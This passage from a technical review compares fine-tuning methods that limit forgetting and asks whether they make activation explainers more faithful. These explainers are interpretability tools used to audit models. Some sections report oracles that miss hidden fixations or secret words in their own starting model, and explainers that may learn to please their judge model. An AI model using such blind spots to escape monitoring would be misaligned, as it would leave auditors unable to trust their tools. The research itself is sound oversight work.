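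*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this direction of the KL divergence uses samples from the model being trained, while supervised training corresponds to the opposite direction and uses a fixed set of answers. The penalty therefore applies to whatever the model currently generates, but only on the prompts in the training set. It also can't restore abilities that the reference model has already lost.

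Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to need the penalty to keep forgetting low. Shenfeld and colleagues used none. *Denser ≠ Better*, a study of self-distillation discussed below, reports that Lai and colleagues (2025) also found that explicit KL penalties are not the main reason reinforcement learning protects old abilities.

### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and many tasks come only with example answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to learn from such examples while still training on the model's own text. They use one model as both student and teacher. The student gets the question $x$. The teacher also gets a worked example $c$ and a request to answer in its own way. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next token toward the teacher's:

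$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

In practice, they got better results with the two models swapped in this formula.

The method assumes that the model can do the task once it has seen an answer. On a test of choosing software tools, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the problems without the examples and 100% with them. The teacher's outputs also differed from the original model's about half as much as the outputs of a model given ordinary supervised training.

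In one experiment, the team trained a reasoning model on medical questions whose answers included no reasoning. This resembles training an explainer because the answers were short. Ordinary training lowered the model's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and made its responses 29% shorter. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened responses by only 9%.

The method needs about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised training and takes about four times as long. It did worse than supervised training on a 3-billion-parameter model. The team also found it hard to teach behavior that differs greatly from what the model already does, and that difficulty may be a problem for verbalizers. The student sometimes began answers with phrases like "Based on the text...", though it had been given no text. A verbalizer trained with a teacher that is given a summary of the whole passage could similarly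 learn to report details that the activation doesn't contain.

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested SDPO, a related method in which the teacher sees feedback or a correct solution. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, and compared SDPO with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. After the first stage, SDPO scored 56.4% on mathematics and GRPO scored 44.7%. By the end, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4% and its tool-use score to 9.9%, compared with the original model's 48.9% on tool use. A version of SDPO with rapid teacher updates fell to near zero after the third stage. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

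They attribute this to SDPO training the student to match the teacher at every token, including quirks of wording and reasoning unrelated to correctness. A reward for correct answers alone leaves the model free to keep its own style. So training a model on its own text doesn't guarantee that it will forget little, because forgetting also depends on the training target.

### What LoRA limits

LoRA restricts the form of the update. A weight matrix of 4096 by 4096, a common size in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 64, LoRA trains one matrix of 4096 by 64 and another of 64 by 4096:

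$$\frac{2 \times 4096 \times 64}{4096 \times 4096} = \frac{524{,}288}{16{,}777{,}216} \approx 3.1\%$$

At rank 16, the share is 0.8%, but the product of the two thin matrices can still change every entry of the large one by any amount. LoRA limits the number of independent directions in which the matrix can change. It assumes the new task needs only a few, and the hope is that changes in so few directions will do little damage to old abilities.

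For some time the main evidence was *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, in which Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on programming and mathematics. After training on programming instructions, the rank-64 LoRA model averaged 50.9% on three general tests, compared with 41.4% for the fully fine-tuned model. But the LoRA model solved only 41.7% of programming problems after four passes through the data, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% at its best. A rank-256 LoRA model matched full fine-tuning on programming and still forgot less, but in mathematics it forgot nearly as much.

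Later work suggests that much of LoRA's advantage came from the choice of learning rate. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out that Biderman and colleagues compared the methods only at the learning rate best for the new task. Liu and colleagues reproduced the earlier result that way, but when they tried a range of rates on GPT-2, every LoRA model had a fully fine-tuned counterpart that forgot less and learned at least as much, provided full fine-tuning used the same optimizer as the original training. They found the same pattern with Llama-2-7B.

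Other comparisons are mixed. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, but caused more at high learning rates. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), the two methods taught Qwen2.5-1.5B almost the same number of new answers on a medical test, but the model forgot 286 old answers with LoRA and 264 with full fine-tuning. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) found that, of six methods that train few parameters, LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings.

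A model that forgets less can still be less accurate overall. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, on a series of tasks. Forgetting fell from 19.9% with full fine-tuning to 0.6% with LoRA, but average accuracy at the end was also lower with LoRA, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%, presumably because the LoRA model had learned less of each task.

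Developers typically train activation oracles with LoRA, but these results mean we can't assume that the oracles forget only a little. Developers can also combine LoRA with replay, as Lu and colleagues did.

### Lower learning rates and early stopping

A lower learning rate makes each update smaller. In the model that adds two weights, this wouldn't help, because training would still end at (3, 1), just more slowly. In real networks, the learning rate can also affect which solution training finds. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes low rates as an implicit form of regularization that preserves the original model's features.

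Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that supervised training's reputation for forgetting is exaggerated because researchers usually choose the settings that do best on the new task. They repeated the tool-use experiment from the self-distillation study with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. Qwen2.5-7B scored 1 point lower on tool use than with the most aggressive settings, but 9 points higher on its old abilities.

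The researchers then chose settings for both self-distillation and supervised training by adding the gain on the new task to the change in old abilities. On chemistry questions, supervised training gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4 on old abilities, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On bar exam questions, supervised training gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. When the researchers allowed a loss of at most 3 points, the gains on bar exam questions fell to 7.3 for supervised training and 18.5 for self-distillation. So a low learning rate sometimes protects old abilities with little effect on the new task, but it can also prevent most of the learning.

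Developers can't easily tell from the training itself which case they are in. Joshi and colleagues tracked the new-task loss and how far the weights had moved, and neither measure distinguished runs that forgot a lot from runs that forgot little. But three tests, of general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests, led to the same choice of settings as the full set of nine, and developers of explainers could feasibly run three.

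Early stopping limits how long the model trains, so the model misses whatever it would have learned later. Biderman and colleagues found that forgetting tended to worsen with longer training, so stopping early should help somewhat. But in one run by Joshi and colleagues, severe forgetting began so early that they concluded fewer passes through the data would not have prevented it.

If most of the damage happens early, training could start slowly and speed up later. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, prove, under some assumptions about the network, that the forgetting caused by one step has an upper limit that depends mainly on the learning rate times the square root of the current loss $\mathcal{L}_t$. Their method, FINCH, keeps this product roughly constant:

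$$\eta_t = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_t}}$$

When the loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles, up to a fixed maximum. The table compares FINCH with several of the other methods for teaching models facts about invented authors. The changes are averages over four general tests.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: change on general tests | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: change on general tests |
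|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| Low learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 83.5% | −5.4 | 82.8% | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| Averaging old and new weights | 82.5% | −15.7 | 80.8% | −20.2 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

The low learning rate hurt performance much more here than for chemistry or tool use, perhaps because the models had to learn facts they had never seen. Prashant and colleagues chose the settings for the competing methods by their scores on the new task, the practice Joshi and colleagues criticize. Other settings might have caused less forgetting, so the table may overstate FINCH's advantage.

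### Averaging old and new weights

A developer can also let the model change freely and then move it part of the way back:

$$W = (1 - s)\,W_{\text{old}} + s\,W_{\text{new}}$$

In the model that adds two weights, averaging (1, 1) and (3, 1) with $s$ = 0.5 gives (2, 1), the same compromise as EWC. In a large network, averaging depends on the models between the old and new ones also working well. This can fail badly. In the table, the averaged models forgot more than those with ordinary fine-tuning.

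It worked better for Wang and colleagues, who applied it to the model they had trained on mathematics with SDPO. They kept only the strongest directions of the weight change and halved their size. The model's score on logic puzzles rose from 74.5% to 79.4%, close to the original model's 81.6%. But its score on competition mathematics fell from 56.4% to 50.2%, still far above the original model's 32.7%.

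Averaging repeatedly during training may be safer than averaging once at the end, because the model stays closer to the original throughout. *ORBIT* (2026) found that training language models for retrieval caused severe forgetting, and that only the methods that averaged repeatedly kept reasonable scores on both retrieval and ordinary text. *Forget About It* (2025) also tested averaging with a fixed earlier checkpoint during training. It recommends trying this before more complex methods, but found that it sometimes did no better than replay.

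## Have these protections made explanations more faithful?

Nobody has shown that these protections make explanations more faithful. Researchers use KL penalties, LoRA and mixed training data mainly to keep the text readable and the training stable, and they have rarely compared explanations with and without these protections. The clearest reductions in false claims have come from changing what the explainer is rewarded for or what kind of text it writes.

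### The supervised start and the KL penalty

The supervised warm start and the KL penalty both help keep an NLA's explanations readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the warm start because some early runs without it produced garbled text while FVE rose.

This is the clearest case of a protection preserving an ability an explainer needs, since people can't learn from a garbled explanation. But the protection only made the explanations readable. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs with both protections, and at least two-thirds of the NLAs' claims were already bad when reinforcement learning began.

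Chalnev independently trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor, also with a supervised start and a KL penalty, and the system had much the same limits. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that its explanations were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good. Linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

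The penalty also can't protect anything its reference model has already lost. In the NLAs of Bazzani and Mossing, the reference is the run's starting checkpoint. If that checkpoint is the verbalizer after the warm start, the penalty can't restore anything the warm start removed.

### Staying close also preserves mistakes

A penalty for moving away from the reference model preserves its faults as well as its strengths. Suppose the reference verbalizer is nine times as likely to write that Maria is stranded in Milan as to write the same explanation without the city. If the city makes no difference to the reconstruction, both versions get the same reward and the ratio stays at nine to one. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the version without Milan would need 2.2$\beta$ more reward to become equally likely. Dingeto found that most specific claims have little effect on the reconstruction, so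 many invented details could survive training. A weaker penalty would make them easier to remove, but it would also do less to prevent garbled text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the warm-start summaries introduce "unknown biases". They prompted Claude to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read the text, and they admit that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". To limit the bias, they used mostly ordinary text for the warm start, because Claude might otherwise have speculated about the motives of an assistant in a chat, but they didn't study this carefully. The style of the summaries lasted through the rest of training, and the habit of supplying plausible details may have lasted too. The NLA that began with deliberately false summaries never became accurate.

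Oracles can also inherit problems from their starting model. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues on versions of the OLMo-2 model with a fixation on either Italian food or military submarines. The oracle built on each version was worse at detecting that version's fixation but still detected the other. Twenty models with secret words showed the same pattern, which adds to the evidence for the blind spots that Bersia and Gaintseva found. Keeping an oracle close to a starting model that has a hidden quirk could help preserve the blind spot, though nobody seems to have tested whether stronger regularization makes it worse.

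### LoRA and mixed data

Bersia and Gaintseva trained their oracles with typical settings, using LoRA at rank 64, a learning rate of 0.00001 and a single pass through the data. These settings limit how much the model can change, but the researchers took most of their training setup from earlier work and weren't testing whether it prevented forgetting. Li, Guo and colleagues found that their LoRA and fully fine-tuned explainers scored almost the same, so either LoRA didn't protect much or the abilities it protected made little difference to the explanations.

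Mixing different explaining tasks seems to help. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on one, two or three kinds of activation-reading task, and the full mixture gave the best result in 10 of 12 comparisons. It also contained the most examples, so variety may not be the only reason it did better. Bauer and colleagues also advise mixing tasks at every stage. But both results are about explaining skills, and neither study added ordinary conversation to preserve what the original model could do.

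Half the activations used in the reinforcement learning of Anthropic's open-model NLAs came from chats. But the verbalizer still received its usual prompt and wrote its usual kind of explanation, so this did not train it to answer users.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* comes closest to real chat replay. It trained Qwen3.6-27B to act as an observer that answers questions about the assistant's behavior. The assistant and the observer share weights, so training one can change the other. To counter this, between steps of observer training, the researchers had the model respond to ordinary chat prompts and moved its output probabilities back toward the original model's. They report that this preserved the assistant's capabilities.

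They also had a reason that applies to any explainer built into its own target. The training answers described the original assistant, so if the assistant had drifted far enough, the observer would have learned to describe a model that no longer existed. The assistant did drift somewhat, but this did little harm. The observer's average AUROC was 0.907 on conversations with the original assistant and 0.899 on those with the changed one.

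This shows that a model can practice ordinary chat during explainer training and still explain well. We can't tell from these results whether the chat practice improved the explanations, because the reported comparisons don't include an observer trained without it.

### A reward for true claims

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims directly. They took three NLAs that had finished 500 steps of reinforcement learning and trained each for another 50 steps with an extra reward from Claude Opus 4.8. The judge saw the text that the target model had read, four continuations sampled from a model, and a group of explanations in random order. It gave each explanation a score $s$ from 1 to 9 for accuracy, and the total reward became

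$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{reconstruction}} + 0.0213 \cdot \frac{s - 5}{4}$$

A score of 5 therefore leaves the reward unchanged, and a score of 9 adds 0.0213. The researchers chose this number so that the judge's scores would account for about half of the variation in reward. They also phased in the extra reward over the first 25 steps.

The claims that the judge could check against the text became substantially more accurate. Most other scores held up, but the NLAs got worse at mentioning a concept that the researchers had added to the target's activations. This may be a direct result of using support from the text as a stand-in for faithfulness. An added concept is in the activation but not in the text, so a verbalizer that has learned to stay close to the text may leave it out. The judge also ignored claims about the target model's inner state, so the reward did not directly make those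 claims more truthful, although they are often the ones an auditor cares about most.

The researchers had first tried penalizing false claims throughout training. That also reduced false claims, but apparently by making the explanations vaguer and more hedged. One source text was a Korean language program's announcement that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty throughout described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", which is true but would fit many other texts.

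The judge was instructed to give almost no credit for vague statements, so the vagueness of the explanations needs explaining. The judge was also instructed to penalize wrong details heavily and to prefer a short, correct explanation to a detailed one with errors, which makes it safe to leave out a doubtful detail.

In explanations from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA, for instance, 64% of the themes and 24% of the details were correct. If the NLA dropped all the details from an explanation with five of each, its accuracy would rise from 44% to 64% without the NLA getting any better at reading activations. The reader would avoid 3.8 false claims on average but also lose 1.2 true ones, which may have been the most informative part of the explanation.

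That trade can be worthwhile. If the activation doesn't contain information about which university hosted the event, "likely university setting" is the right answer. It becomes a problem when the verbalizer also drops details that it could have read correctly. The short phase seems to have mostly avoided this, since the average vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

Bazzani and Mossing compared each NLA with its own earlier checkpoint, but not with a version trained for 50 more steps without a judge. The judge, Opus 4.8, also graded the final claims, so the verbalizers may have partly learned what it accepts. Still, the improvement came quickly, with no training on general knowledge and no change meant to prevent forgetting. This suggests that the verbalizer could avoid at least some false claims without recovering lost knowledge. It may have forgotten some facts anyway, because a model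 can also learn not to guess about facts it has lost. Flow-NLA made fewer bad claims after a different change to the reward, but its results leave the same uncertainty.

Bauer and colleagues had less success when they tried to improve finished oracles with judges. Training on pairs of better and worse answers was unstable and often led to mode collapse, where a model produces the same few answers whatever the input. They also tried reinforcement learning with a list of criteria, such as whether the answer was specific and whether it changed when the activations came from a different context. Some scores rose and others fell. The main obstacle was that the judge couldn't reliably distinguish good oracle answers from bad ones. Judging was easier in Bazzani and Mossing's work because their judge could compare most claims with a text.

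### Recovering the text before answering questions

An oracle reads an activation and answers a question in one step, so a wrong answer could come from either the reading or the answering. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) split the task between two models. The first, called the inverter, tries to reconstruct the source text from the activation at the text's last token, without seeing any question. A separate language model then answers questions using only the reconstruction. A user can read the reconstruction to see where an answer came from.

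The inverter first trains on short texts of up to 64 tokens, using LoRA and a small network that converts the activation into word-like vectors. It then writes eight reconstructions of each text, and the researchers score them with

$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

where $G$ measures whether the reconstruction supports the right answer to a question about the gist, $D$ does the same for a detail, and $A$ measures the overlap in names and numbers with the source. They pick a better reconstruction $z^+$ and a worse one $z^-$, and apply direct preference optimization (DPO), a way to train on such pairs without reinforcement learning:

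$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(z^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^+ \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(z^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^- \mid h)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the inverter makes the better text more likely and the worse text less likely, relative to a frozen reference copy. Comparing with the reference limits drift, much as a KL penalty does. But each new round used the previous round's model as the reference, so the inverter could move further from its starting point with every round.

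When Llama-3.1-8B read its own activations, its average score for gist and detail rose from 0.458 after supervised training to 0.608 after four rounds of DPO. The best competing explainer scored 0.492. A much smaller inverter, Qwen3-4B, scored 0.624 on the same activations. On Qwen3-4B's own activations, further supervised training on only the better reconstructions hardly helped, so training evidently needed to include the worse ones too.

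The writing got worse at the same time, with the share of Llama's reconstructions that were mostly repetition rising from 0.6% to 28%. A model's writing can therefore get worse while the model gets better at conveying what an activation contains, so bad prose is a poor measure of how much of that ability it has lost.

The gains may also be smaller than they look, because Qwen3-32B both supplied the rewards for gist and detail and graded the final test. In the test on Qwen3-4B, one round of DPO raised the detail score from 0.335 to 0.403, while the overlap in names and numbers fell from 0.232 to 0.228.

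Zhao and colleagues also tested explainers for Llama on 250 one-sentence summaries of clinical notes, a type of text not in the training data. The last row is the question-answering model's score with no information about the patient.

| Explainer | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | 8% | 87% | 32% | 100% | 46% |
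| Activation oracle | 1% | 99% | 33% | 99% | 52% |
| LatentQA explainer | 9% | 90% | 39% | 100% | 50% |
| Inverter after supervised training | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% | 38% |
| Inverter after four rounds of DPO | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% | 51% |
| No information | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% | 11% |

Preference training didn't cause the large drop in invented names. The inverter already invented few names after supervised training, and DPO slightly raised the number. The drop more likely comes from splitting the work between two models. An explainer that has to answer a question about the patient's name needs to supply one, while the inverter can write a sentence without a name, leaving the second model no name to report.

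Most of the improvement on names therefore came from leaving them out. DPO improved the reports of the main complaint, but afterward the inverter no longer did better than guessing on the patient's sex, perhaps because the rewards seldom depended on such details. Nothing here suggests that reduced forgetting led the inverter to fabricate less. The method also recovers only the source text, so an auditor who already has the transcript may learn little from it. Zhao and colleagues didn't include an NLA in the comparison.

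### Writing examples instead of descriptions

An explainer can also avoid making claims altogether. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to write a text that puts the target model into a similar internal state. They call it a maximally-activating example metamodel, or MAEM. The score for a text $x$, given a vector $v$, is

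$$s(v, x) = \max_t\, \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big)$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the target's activation at token $t$ as it reads the text. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Anyone with the target model can check this score by running the text through it. The check also prevents the private code that can develop in an NLA, because the target model is frozen and can't learn new meanings for words.

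In one test, the source was a sentence about a woman whose letters stopped coming after a telegram, with no mention of war. From the activation at the final period, the MAEM wrote a sentence about a woman who "didn't speak of the war", and added a coat in a closet and some cold tea. The coat would be a confabulation in an NLA explanation, but in an example text it isn't a claim about the source. The reader still has to work out that the war matters and the coat doesn't. Šekrst and Geld object that NLAs identify a state without explaining it. An example text isn't meant to explain the state.

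On held-out activations, a single attempt by the MAEM scored an average cosine of 0.80, after a correction for what all activations have in common. The best match from a search through 10 million tokens of ordinary text scored 0.60. NLA explanations scored 0.64 to 0.74 when the researchers ran them through the target in the same way, though the NLA had not been trained for this.

The examples also helped a language model pick the concept behind a vector from ten options. It chose correctly 95.8% of the time with the MAEM's examples and 92.8% with NLA explanations, which isn't a significant difference. The NLA was clearly better when the target had to work out an unstated fact on the way to an answer. Its explanations named that fact in 81.5% of cases, compared with 50% for the MAEM, but were about four times as long.

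De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained the MAEM without a KL penalty. After supervised training on pairs of vectors and texts, they used reinforcement learning with only a small penalty for length. An independent model still assigned slightly higher probability to the MAEM's texts than to the original passages, so an explainer doesn't always need a KL penalty to keep writing fluently. The reward itself may have kept the text fluent, because ordinary text normally produces the target's activations. The task is also close to what a language model did before fine-tuning. The researchers didn't report the MAEM's other abilities, and they caution that its text might degrade with longer training.

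Some of its failures are hard to attribute to lost ability. The team tested it on 512 features from a sparse autoencoder, and for 6.5% of them, none of its 64 attempts activated the feature. But a language model shown ordinary text that activated these features could write new text that also activated them. De Schamphelaere and colleagues conjecture that a single vector doesn't always convey the context in which a feature becomes active. If they are right, oracles and NLAs should have trouble with the same features, however well they keep their original abilities.
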